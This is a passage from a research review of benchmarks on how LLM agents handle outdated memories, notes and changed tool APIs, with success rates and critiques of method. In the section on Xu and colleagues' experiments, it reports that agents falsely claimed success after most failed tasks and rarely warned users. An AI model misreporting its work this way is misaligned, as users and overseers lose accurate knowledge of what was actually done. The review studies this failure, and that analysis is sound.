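OpenAI's GPT-4o died in 74.4% of episodes with the outdated notes and 28.0% with no notes. Its success rate was 14.4% with the notes and 28.8% without them. The other three models also died more often with the notes: 49.6% versus 30.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21.6% versus 1.6% for GLM-5.1, and 12.0% versus 8.0% for Qwen3.6-Plus. GLM-5.1's figures warrant some caution because its success rates under three of the four ways of handling memory are identical to three decimal places in all three patterns of change.

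The length of the fatal episodes supports the idea that the notes caused the deaths. With outdated notes, GPT-4o and Claude died after about 8 steps on average, while their successful runs took between 14 and 15. Without notes, Claude's fatal runs lasted 16 steps. The agents with notes seem to have walked straight into cells marked safe in them.

The longer prompt is unlikely to explain any of the deaths, although no condition tested 64 accurate notes. In another condition, a filter shows the model the current grid and ten notes at a time before the game, asks which notes are stale, and deletes those. GPT-4o's death rate fell to 31.6% with this filter, close to its rate without notes, even though most of the notes remained. Asking GPT-4o to check all 64 notes at once helped much less, with a death rate of 66.0%.

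Better filtering would not have raised GPT-4o's success rate much further. When Sun and Zhang used the true state of each cell to delete every stale note and no others, the success rate stayed within two percentage points of the filter's. The remaining failures were mostly due to poor navigation, since GPT-4o often died even with the full grid in view and no notes. The experiment measures the harm from stale notes in a setting where even accurate notes have almost no benefit, because the grid is always visible.

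Stale notes were harder to detect when the current grid was shown as an image rather than as text. Detection was measured by F1, which combines the share of stale notes a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. All four navigating models averaged above 0.88 with the grid as text. With the same grid as an image, Qwen3.6-Plus kept nearly the same score (0.887), while GPT-4o lost about 0.6 and GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the notes that called a lethal hole safe and 5.0% of the notes that correctly called a cell safe, so the image's contents had almost no effect on its judgement. Its explanations were still fluent and expressed no doubt.

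### Updates buried in a long conversation

In the grid, the old and new versions of a cell share its coordinates, but in a long conversation the agent has to find every statement about a quantity and work out which ones still apply. Fan and colleagues found state drift in such conversations, meaning that the model acts on a stale or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in the prompt.

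One of their cases shows how broad that definition is. Over several sessions, a user mentions a 5-gallon fish tank, a 20-gallon tank that takes up a whole conversation, and, once in passing, a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. The user later asks how many tanks there are, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid". The right answer is three, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered two. The model had left out a fact that the user mentioned only once, and nothing in this case had gone out of date.

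Omissions of this kind seem to make up much of the total. Of the 16 failures the judges attributed to drift, ten came from questions that draw on several sessions. Only two came from questions about a fact that the user had updated, the type closest to a stale note. The result shows that models can lose track of facts in their prompt, but it provides little evidence about outdated ones.

The labels are uncertain. Of the 36 failures, DeepSeek-V4 attributed 63.9% to drift and GPT-4o attributed 55.6%, with both judges doing so for 44.4%. The two agreed on 69.4% of cases, a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For two runs of the same DeepSeek judge, Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 and raw agreement of 77.8%. These figures are inconsistent, since 77.8% agreement on a yes-or-no decision allows a kappa of at most about 0.58. Two human annotators also labelled 12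 cases, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. The annotators agreed with each other on 83.3% of these cases (a kappa of 0.43), but one agreed with the judge on only 58.3% and the other on 41.7%. The judge labelled 50.0% of the cases as drift, while the annotators labelled 8.3% and 25.0%.

The team's own benchmark, StateMemBench, avoids this labelling problem by setting the cause of failure in advance. A program generates a sequence of rules and updates and computes the right answer by replaying all of them. It also computes the answers a reader would reach by taking shortcuts, such as picking the option mentioned most often. A scenario is a trap if a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one trap, a research group decides that the model with the best score goes in the main table of its paper. BERT leads with 0.448 and colleagues keep calling it their reference point, but someone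 mentions once that logistic regression has reached 0.695. An agent that answers "BERT" when asked which model belongs in the table has fallen for the trap.

With the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each answered only 14.9% of the 322 questions correctly, and gave the trap answer on 64.0% and 65.5%, respectively. The best model tested this way, GPT-5.4-Nano, was right on 27.7%. The benchmark includes controls in which the older value is still right, so an agent cannot score well by always choosing the latest mention. The trap-answer rates are high partly because the scenarios were selected to defeat shortcuts. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek got 88% of the questions right when all the evidence was in the prompt.

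On 60 scenarios, Fan and colleagues had the model list the starting value, each revision and the current value of everything relevant to the question before answering, and then apply rules such as recalculating any figure that depends on a changed one. This structured history raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 28.3% to 71.7% when it used notes from Mem0, a widely used memory system. Writing a general extract of the same length instead raised accuracy to 56.7%, so over half of the gain came from having another look at the conversation. On LongMemEval, which has more ordinary questions, the structured history gave DeepSeek no consistent advantage over the general extract. That result is the better guide to how much the structure helps, because the rules were designed with the traps in the 60 scenarios in mind.

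### Changes that are only implied

People often reveal that something has changed without saying so. A user who once asked for cycling gear for a daily commute may later ask how to recover from a broken leg, without mentioning the bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict* and includes 400 scenarios built around it, each hidden in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, it concerns something else that affects the earlier fact, as with the broken leg.

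Each scenario comes with three questions. For the cyclist, they are:

- a direct question: does the user still commute by bike?
- a question with an outdated premise: since the user rides every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan?
- a request for advice that mentions neither fact: can the assistant suggest a way to get to work this week?

The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted. The last two columns are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

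| Question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct | 30.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same fact, outdated premise | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same fact, advice | 11.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Linked fact, direct | 9.5 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Linked fact, outdated premise | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
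| Linked fact, advice | 1.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any model without an added memory system. It usually recognised the change when asked directly, but it accepted the outdated premise in most questions that contained one. These questions are probably the least clear-cut, because a cyclist with a broken leg might still want a maintenance plan. The judge looks for signs that the answer accounts for the change, so a useful plan that doesn't mention the leg would fail.

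An implied change is harder to handle than an open contradiction such as "I no longer live in Seattle", which names the old fact and cancels it. Chao and colleagues rejected any new remark that openly contradicted the old one or reused its objects or setting. Memory systems typically retrieve notes that resemble the question, and a question about commuting resembles the note about cycling far more than the one about a broken leg. Even with both notes in the prompt, the model has to infer that a person with a broken leg can't cycle. The lower scores on linked facts fit this explanation, since those facts require the extra inference. However, the scenarios don't include a version with the change stated openly, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from leaving the change implied.

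The records of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, show failures in updating notes, ranking search results and answering questions. When LightMem stored the new remark, the related old note was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory. For the direct questions, its search returned the new remark among the top 20 results in 77.5% of cases, but ranked the old note first in 88.2%. Even when the new remark was among the results, 56.1% of answers to direct questions and 99.0% of answers to premise questions were wrong.

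CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, tries to settle such conflicts when it stores new information, before anyone asks a question. It works in three steps:

- It extracts possible changes from the new conversation, and a language model decides whether each related old note should stay active, become stale, be replaced or count as unresolved.
- It looks for affected notes beyond the immediate topic. A move to another city, for instance, leads it to reconsider notes about commuting.
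- When a question arrives, it answers from the active notes and treats stale ones as history. If the question assumes something that is no longer true, it rejects the assumption.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Much of the gain came from the premise questions, which the third step directly addresses. Without those questions, CUPMEM averages about 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the whole history, averages about 72%. CUPMEM is also weak at giving advice, scoring 32% and 43%, so marking a note as stale evidently does not ensure that the system plans around the new situation. The same team designed the benchmark and the system, although it fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation and kept them separate from the topics used to generate the scenarios.

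### Changes that should carry over to other facts

CUPMEM has to infer which facts depend on one another. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by having the user state the dependency. In the *Cascade* task, the user might say that if their health condition changes to high blood pressure, their medication should switch to Thrynexol (an invented drug). Later the user reports high blood pressure, and the question is which medication they take. In the *Absence* task, a fact changes but no rule gives the new value of the fact that depended on it, so the right answer is that the value is now uncertain.

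The benchmark has 100 conversation histories of about 35,000 tokens each, with invented names so that models can't answer from their training. The rules form a graph without loops, and a program computes the right answers by following each change through the graph:

*v*\* = φ(*u*\*) if a rule φ exists, and "uncertain" if none does

Here *u*\* is the current value of the fact that changed, and *v*\* is the current value of the fact that depends on it. Since *v*\* may determine another fact, one change can affect a chain of facts.

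Six memory systems, all using GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 2.9% accuracy on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, compared with 62% when they only had to repeat a fact that had not changed. A system earned credit on Cascade or Absence only if it answered correctly both before and after the change. Without this rule, a system that had stored nothing could pass Absence by answering "uncertain". *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reuses the benchmark but scores only the answers given after the change, so its results are not directly comparable.

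Storage does not explain all of the failures. With the full conversation in the prompt and no memory system, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3% and 4% on the two tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% and 35%. The tasks are solvable, since Claude Opus 4.7 answered 91% of questions across all types correctly when the prompt contained only the relevant facts. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the rule and the change among unrelated text and combining them. Part of the Absence result might come from the answer prompt, which asked most of the systems for only a value, but the gap remained when Jung and colleagues optimised the prompt.

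In one case, all six systems gave the same outdated name, but for different reasons. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network, had recorded the rule, the old value and the change, but its search did not return the change. Another system had the change in its daily log but answered from an outdated summary page. The main exception was a simple system that keeps all its notes in one text file. With Opus 4.7 managing the file, it worked out the new value when it stored the change and wrote that value down, so a later search could find the answer directly. This only partly closed the gap and cost about 70 times as much as the baseline.

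### Histories written for the test

Language models wrote most of these conversations to the researchers' specifications. For the scenarios with linked facts, Chao and colleagues told the model to act as an "award-winning mystery novelist" who plants clues in casual remarks. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The right answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a reader might reasonably conclude that they were on holiday. The team also removed any other conversation that hinted at the change, whereas people who have moved house usually mention it more than once. These choices probably make the scenarios harder than ordinary conversation.

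Other choices make the tests easier. Jung and colleagues insert their dependency rules word for word and filter out conversations that contradict the facts. A real history may contain unresolved contradictions and careless notes by the agent about its own work.

As in most knowledge-conflict experiments, the agent cannot look for evidence beyond what it has been given. Rechecking a fact about a user would usually mean asking the user. Asking "Have you moved?" in response to the scorpion would be a good way to handle the uncertainty, but these tests include no user who can answer.

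## Experiments that change tools and records between tasks

Unlike the tests with stored notes, some experiments give an agent working tools, let it complete a task, then change a tool or a record before the next task begins. The agent can discover the change by reading the documentation, querying the system or inspecting the result of its action. Nothing changes while a task is running, so checking once at any point in the new task is enough to detect the change.

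### The same kind of task before and after an update

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client for agents to use through tool calls. Each service has two versions that differ in one detail. The table lists the main changes.

| What differs | One version | Other version | Visible in the tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a field | attendees | guests | yes |
| How to give an event's length | end time | duration in minutes | yes |
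| Names of priority levels | "urgent" to "low" | "p0" to "p3" | yes |
| Direction of the priority scale | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | no |
| Weekday numbering | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | no |
| Month numbering | 1 is January | 0 is January | no |
| Unit of duration | minutes | seconds | no |

A tool definition, which the model receives alongside the conversation, describes the tool's fields. It always matches the running version, but it doesn't show when a number's meaning changes while its range stays the same.

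The agent first completes a task itself, such as scheduling an event, with up to ten attempts. The next message asks for another task of the same kind. In the runs with *valid experience*, the service stays the same, which is the unchanged control. In the runs with *out-of-date experience*, it silently switches to the other version between the two tasks. In the runs with *no experience*, the agent gets only the final task. Each change runs in both directions, so neither version can be the harder one throughout. The measure of harm is

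cost = success with valid experience − success with out-of-date experience.

Xu and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse-Glimmer-30B and MiniMax-M3. They did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers excluded 136 of the 12,624 episodes, nearly all because the agent never succeeded at the earlier task.

They also varied the documentation, which the agent can always search. Complete documentation defines every field and value. Incomplete documentation gives only the range, such as "priority is an integer from 1 to 4". In those runs, the user explains the meaning in the first request ("priority 4 is the highest") but not in the final one.

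The next table shows, as percentages, success rates and how often the agent searched the documentation before its first write (the first call that changes stored data).

| Situation | Success, no experience | Success, valid | Success, out of date | Searched first, no experience | Searched first, out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete documentation, fields missing from the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 26 | 100 | 1 |
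| Complete documentation, current fields in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 | 25 | 6 |
| Complete documentation, number with a new meaning | 88 | 100 | 42 | 70 | 0 |
| Incomplete documentation, number with a new meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 | 35 | 1 |

With incomplete documentation, valid experience raises success from 63% to 100%, and out-of-date experience lowers it to 23%. Part of that drop comes from the test's design. An agent with no experience has to guess, and because the test runs each change in both directions, a fixed guess is right half the time. An agent with out-of-date experience has a rule that the user gave it, and nothing it can read before writing contradicts that rule, so it is hard to call the agent careless for using the old meaning in every first write.

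The agent's mistake was not checking the result, where the service shows the priority in words such as "Highest" or "Low". But across these runs, experience changed what agents wrote and hardly changed how often they checked it. They read back what they had written 33% of the time with no experience, 32% with valid experience and 30% with out-of-date experience.

The runs with complete documentation are better evidence that experience makes agents skip a check. One search would have found the answer, but agents that had done the task before almost never searched. Even when the tool definition showed the change, such as the field name "guests", they used the old form in 69% of first writes. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or a different structure, the agent had not opened the documentation. Agents still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs after one successful call,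 so they were not simply copying old documentation.

The agents rarely warned users about failures. They falsely reported success after all but one of the failures with complete documentation and after 405 of the 438 failures (92%) with incomplete documentation. They told the user that the change had not taken effect in 12 of those 438.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With complete documentation and typed tool definitions, which state each field's type or allowed values, success after a change was 5% for MiniMax-M3, 25% for Muse, 35% for DeepSeek, 38% for Inkling, 70% for GLM and 100% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen used the old form in 88% of its first writes, about as often as the weakest models, but it read back what it had written every time and fixed the error. Across all six models, 94 of the 97 runs that wrote the old form and then read it back succeeded, compared with 1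 of the 184 that did not read it back.

One change, to the mail service's default recipients for replies, did no harm. Agents always specified the recipients, so they succeeded in every run with out-of-date experience.

Xu and colleagues registered their predictions in advance for most of the runs with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation, so the 63%, 100% and 23% results are exploratory. The standard errors are about one percentage point, but they cover only variation between task instances, not between models or services.

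### Notes, scripts and repeated tasks

An agent could do those final tasks without remembering anything. Xu and colleagues also wrote tasks that require remembering an earlier request. In one, the first request defines "my review panel" as two named people, and the final request asks for an event with "my review panel". The agent either kept the earlier experience in its conversation or received it in a new session in one of three stored forms. The table again gives percentages.

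| Where the experience is | Success, no experience | Success, valid | Success, out of date | Old form in first write, out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 7 | 100 | 47 | 83 |
| Memory file written by the agent | 7 | 99 | 72 | 37 |
| Three best-matching entries from that file | 10 | 96 | 76 | 27 |
| Reusable script with a note | 3 | 91 | 61 | 71 |

Out-of-date experience was far better than none in this experiment. The agents got the remembered content, such as the names on the panel, right in at least 95% of first writes. Their errors were in how they passed that content to the service.

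Out-of-date scripts reduced performance by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 to 27 for the other stored forms and 53 for experience in the same conversation. Agents working from stored notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents whose experience was in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues did not test why, but a note may leave out the exact call, which gives the agent a reason to look it up. Between 27% and 40% of the memory files did not record the old field or value.

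More practice lowered success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten. The share of agents that searched the documentation also fell, from 4% to zero. When the earlier experience was still valid, success stayed at 97% or above.

### Remedies and their cost in model calls

Xu and colleagues then added something to the prompt or the service and measured how many agents with out-of-date experience recovered. A *model call* is one request to the language model, so the number of calls roughly measures time and money spent. For comparison, agents with valid experience need 2.9 calls per task when the documentation is complete and 3.1 when it is incomplete. Dashes mark untested combinations.

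| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| Same instruction, in the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | – | – |
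| The documentation itself, in the request | 99% | 2.9 | – | – |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |

The update notice gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation. It hardly helped, so agents can miss a change even when they are notified of an update.

The effect of an instruction to read the documentation before writing depended on where it appeared. In the system prompt, which holds instructions for the whole conversation, it lowered success from 46% to 29%. Agents followed it in 98% of runs in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one. By then the conversation contained both the old documentation and the old call, and 96% of first writes used the old form. When the same instruction came at the end of the user's request, every agent searched.

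Position can't be the whole explanation, though. In the runs with complete documentation, the instruction to read back was also in the system prompt, and the agent did read back in 92% of final tasks. Perhaps agents assumed that reading the documentation once was enough for all later tasks. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash's stated reason was "I already know the format from the previous search." Reading back is different because each action produces a new result that no earlier check covers.

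Pointing an agent to the documentation works only if the documentation contains the answer. When it was incomplete, every agent searched, but success rose by only two points. Reading back helped, but it took more than three times as many calls as an agent with valid experience needs. Even when told to read back, Muse succeeded in only 21% of the tasks with incomplete documentation, compared with 96% for Qwen.

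When nothing has changed, these additions don't help and may still create extra work. The instruction in the request raised the calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the input text by 40%, with success at 100% either way. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often tools change. A service that returns the stored object after every write requires less work from the agent, which needed 2.7 calls when its experience was valid. However, some models did not use the returned object. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the wrong state and did not write again.

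Out-of-date experience stored as notes lowered performance by 27 points. Labeling the notes with the service version reduced the loss to 20 points, and putting the current documentation next to the notes reduced it to 10.

### Histories written by researchers

Many experiments on agent memory save time by giving the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with ones the agents had produced themselves on the same tasks. In one version of the written history, the agent makes the correct call on an earlier task, reads back the stored result and confirms it. In the other, it makes the call and reports that the work is done without reading back the result.

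| Earlier task in the conversation | Read back after the first write | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30% | 46% |
| Written by researchers, with a read-back | 84% | 88% |
| Written by researchers, without a read-back | 17% | 58% |

The agents copied the check along with the call. A study that used the history with a read-back would measure a drop of 11 percentage points instead of 54, so including this one sensible-looking step in an example would hide about four fifths of the failure. Showing agents an example of checking may also be a remedy, since it seems to work about as well as instructing them to check.

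Copying checks from the history does not fully explain the results. Agents given the history without a read-back checked less often than agents with their own history, yet succeeded more often. Something else about the researchers' text must have made agents less likely to use the old form, but the experiment does not show what.

This is a reason to be cautious about tests that supply ready-made transcripts. It applies less to the experiments in which researchers wrote plain facts into memory, such as a room name or the state of a grid cell, because those notes contained no procedure for the agent to copy.

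### Long streams of tasks under a budget

A test with one change and one task shows the immediate damage but not whether the agent recovers. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on streams of 16, 24 or 32 related tasks. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, including train ticketing, clinical records and parcel delivery. It includes 26 silent changes, with at most three per stream. A change may move a delivery folder, cancel a train service or transfer authority to another agency. Eleven of the changes revise a rule, such as which checkout channels a cinema's pricing policy accepts.

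The agent starts each task in a new conversation. It can save facts about where things are to a memory file, add rules about how to act to its skills, and search records of earlier tasks. A second run of the same stream wipes all of this after every task. Each application limits the resources the agent can use for queries and actions. Without that limit, the agent could look everything up again for each task and never need its notes.

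Huang and colleagues score the tasks with a program and the notes with a language model that compares them with a private list of current facts. For each change, they ask how many of the new facts the notes contain after the first affected task:

update coverage = 100 × new facts correctly saved ÷ new facts to be saved.

A second measure rewards early recovery. Let *L* be the number of tasks from the change until the next change or the end of the stream, and let τ be the first of those tasks after which the notes hold all the new facts together with the still-valid ones they held before. Then

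recovery timeliness = 100(*L* − τ + 1) ÷ *L*,

and it is zero if the notes never get there. An agent whose notes are complete after the third of eight tasks scores 75.

The table shows five of the 20 models and the average of all of them. Every score runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Tasks, notes wiped | Tasks, notes kept | First affected task, notes kept | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
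| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 22.9 |
| Average of 20 models | 18.4 | 59.8 | 35.6 | 24.9 | 55.2 |

No model recorded more than 37.63% of the new facts after the first affected task, but much of this shortfall reflects facts the agents had not yet seen. Huang and colleagues traced 122 changed facts in the file-delivery application, counting each model separately. After the first affected task, the agents had not yet read the replacements for 101 of them through the tool that lists them. Three tasks later, they had read the replacements for 118, and in 104 of those cases the notes were correct after the task in which the agent first read the new fact. In this application, at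 least, agents usually recorded a change once they saw it.

The agents did not always keep corrected facts in their notes. Of the same 122 facts, 14 were correct in the notes after the change but missing or wrong again by the fourth affected task. In one case, Qwen3.8-Max saved the new folder identifiers but dropped them two tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote new identifiers into its memory file but left the old ones in a skill, so its notes contradicted each other.

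Huang and colleagues also followed 487 cases in which the notes had correctly recorded every fact that was about to change, to separate revising a fact from learning it for the first time. The notes contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task, then 43%, 59% and 65% after the next three. They contained between 88% and 91% of the still-valid facts throughout. Agents mostly edited their notes without damaging the still-valid facts, but about a third of the replacements were still missing after four tasks.

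Checking too much can also make an agent fail. In one clinical-records task, the agent had to correct four records within a limit of 17 units. Each lookup used five units and each correction used two, so making all four corrections left enough for only one lookup. GPT-5.4 had correct notes for all four records but made three lookups anyway, which left enough units for only one correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 trusted their notes and made all four corrections. The application's only change came in the next task, so trusting the notes was the right choice here.

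Each model ran each stream only once in each condition, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-6 Astra judged all the notes, including its own. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with about 99% of its decisions. This agreement shows that the scoring is consistent but not that it is correct, because both judges come from OpenAI and used the same instructions.

### When old experience is better than none

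ReScopeBench shows a large benefit from keeping experience, while Xu and colleagues found that agents did worse with it. Both results can be right, because the effect of experience depends on how well an agent does without it and how many of its tasks follow an unnoticed change.

Let *v* be the success rate with valid experience, *o* with out-of-date experience and *n* with none, and let *f* be the share of tasks in which the experience is out of date. Keeping the experience gives an average success of (1 − *f*)*v* + *fo*, which is higher than *n* as long as

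*f* < (*v* − *n*) ÷ (*v* − *o*).

With the figures for incomplete documentation, the limit is (1.00 − 0.63) ÷ (1.00 − 0.23), or about 0.48, so an agent should keep its experience unless nearly half its tasks follow a change it missed. When the tool definition lists the current fields, agents without experience succeed every time, so *v* − *n* is zero and experience cannot raise success. In the review panel tasks, agents succeed more often with out-of-date experience than with none, so an agent should keep its experience however often the service changes.

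ReScopeBench resembles the review-panel tasks. The budgets prevent an agent from rediscovering everything, so it scores only 18 on average without its notes. A change also leaves many of the notes valid. The agent can repair the others over the following tasks, which lowers *f*, whereas Xu and colleagues stop after one task.

Errors help agents correct outdated information. In the file-delivery application, GPT-5.5 tried to use an outdated folder identifier, and the application rejected the request. The agent saved a warning, looked up the new identifier two tasks later and reused it in five more tasks without another lookup. Xu and colleagues' services, like some production interfaces, accept outdated requests, so nothing prompts the agent to investigate.

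ReScopeBench doesn't show whether its agents would have done better without notes in the first task after a change. All 20 models scored higher with notes on those tasks than without notes on the whole stream, but that compares different tasks. On matching tasks, the advantage of keeping notes shrank by 36 to 40 points when a change affected the structure of the data, the route through the tools or the available resources. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was within 0.2 points of its earlier level after changes to structure, but still 8.7 points lower after changes to the tools, although there were only two such changes.

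Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a system called ProEvolve to give agents the same tasks in several linked versions of an environment, with or without traces or summaries of their work in earlier versions. According to Xu and colleagues, agents given this material made fewer tool calls but did not succeed more often, and in several settings they succeeded less often. Li and colleagues suggest that agents with summaries relied on outdated beliefs about which tools existed, even though they could have checked the current list. They base this explanation on an analysis of failures, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often agents checked the list.

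### Altered shops and maps, and a module that tests memories

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, compare agents with and without memory directly, before and after a change. They altered three standard environments:

- In WebShop, a simulated online store, clicking "Buy Now" leads to an advertising page with several buttons. Only one completes the purchase, and the experimenters change which one it is.
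- In FrozenLake, the grid game in which the player must avoid holes, they move the holes.
- In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they weaken the engine.

The agent can detect other changes only from its score. In the store, a request for a "warm color" first means yellow and later means red. On the lake, the two goals swap rewards, so the better destination becomes the worse one.

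The table gives GPT-4o's success rate over 20 rounds in each phase. "Plain retrieval" means the agent receives past experiences from the same situation.

| Agent | Shop: before | After first change | After second change | Lake: before | After first change | After second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Plain retrieval | 85% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
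| MemoryBank (old memories fade) | 85% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 45% |
| Plain retrieval with GLOVE | 85% | 85% | 95% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The falls from 85% to zero don't show that stale memory was worse than none, because the agent without memory also failed almost every time. The hidden change in the shop is more informative. After it, the agent without memory scored 87.5, while the four agents with ordinary memory systems scored between 75 and 81, down from 98.8 or more. The order was reversed on the lake with swapped rewards, where agents with memory scored 50 to 57.5 and the agent without memory scored zero. This fits the inequality above. GPT-4o could shop fairly well without memory, so bad memories could lower its score, but it could not cross the lake without memory. In MountainCar, three of the four memory systems still succeeded in at least 90% of rounds with the weaker engine.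 The fourth, Generative Agents, which draws general lessons from its stored experiences, fell from 100% to 95% and then to 70%.

GLOVE is an added module that treats each memory as a guess about how the environment behaves. It works as follows:

- After every action, it retrieves the stored outcomes of the same action in the same situation.
- If the new outcome made up less than a set share of them, it counts as a surprise.
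- After enough surprises in a row, the module has the agent repeat the action several times.
- It then deletes the old records and saves the new outcomes.

Yin and Du derive how many repetitions, α, are enough when an action has *K* possible outcomes:

α ≥ 2(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

Here ε is the largest total error the user will accept in the estimated probabilities, and δ is the risk of exceeding it. With two possible outcomes, an error of at most 25 percentage points in each probability (ε = 0.5) and a 5% risk, the formula gives 36 repetitions. If the action always has the same result, as on a web page that behaves consistently, one repetition is enough.

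The module restored most of the lost performance in the shop and on the lake. But it did not help one of the four memory systems in the shop, whose score after the hidden change stayed at 75. Because repeating actions takes extra steps, Yin and Du also compared GLOVE with simpler ways of updating memory, using the model Qwen3-30B and giving every method 310 steps after the lake first changed. GLOVE used 30 of them for checks and reached the goal 31 times. The best simpler method, which periodically clears the memory, reached it 18 times.

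An obvious rule is to keep only the latest outcome of each action, but it can fail when an outdated memory leads the agent to avoid the action that would correct it. After the first change, the agent learned that moving down from a certain position led into a hole. The second change made the move safe again, but the agent never tried it in 381 actions and failed all 20 rounds. Reading back cannot catch this error, because the agent takes no action whose result it could inspect. The agent has to deliberately test a memory it has no current reason to doubt, and GLOVE's comparison of outcomes alone would not make it do so. Yin and Du report that the module also selects suspect records for testing.

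Repeating an action is harmless in a game, but a shopping agent should not buy an item several times to check the result. For cases like this, GLOVE has a slower mode that hides the contradicted memory and waits for new evidence from normal use. On the lake, the agent in this mode recovered at episode 32 instead of 26 after the first change, and at episode 54 instead of 45 after the second.

### Commands that trade names

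In the experiments described so far, the tools had meaningful names, so an agent that doubted its memory could use common sense to guess what a tool did. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 28 undocumented tools with random names such as "fn_3d8a", and the agent has to learn by trial what each one does. It then works through five tasks in one session, with 100 actions for each.

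In the condition with changes, seven of the 28 names swap functions before each task after the first, for a total of four changes per five-task session. Names never change functions during a task. Toh and colleagues describe the change as "mid-episode", but they use "episode" to mean the whole session.

Across 15 models, agents completed all five tasks in an average of 93% of sessions when the tools had readable names, 32% when the names were random, and 23% when the random names also changed. The paper's headline drop from 93% to 3% also includes the effects of random timeouts and strict time limits, so most of it is unrelated to outdated information. When names changed, Qwen 3.6 27B dropped from 55% to 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 100% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every session but needed 194 actions instead of 116.

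Toh and colleagues count *stale calls*, in which an agent uses a name that no longer runs the function it used to, and interpret them as a sign that the agent is holding on to an old belief. Some stale calls are unavoidable, because an agent learns that a name has moved only by trying it. Each task needs four functions and a quarter of the names move, so even an agent with perfect records would make about one stale call per task. Claude Sonnet 5 finished all 20 sessions, which included 80 tasks that followed a change, and made 70 stale calls in total. That is about 0.9 per task, so the totals show no sign that it was holding on to old beliefs. The published average of 2.33 must leave out many of those 80 tasks.

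Qwen 3.6 27B made 165 stale calls, at least two for every task after a change. In one session, a command that had searched for files began to return empty lists. Qwen attributed this to a wrong search pattern rather than to the change, and called the same command with small variations for several more steps.

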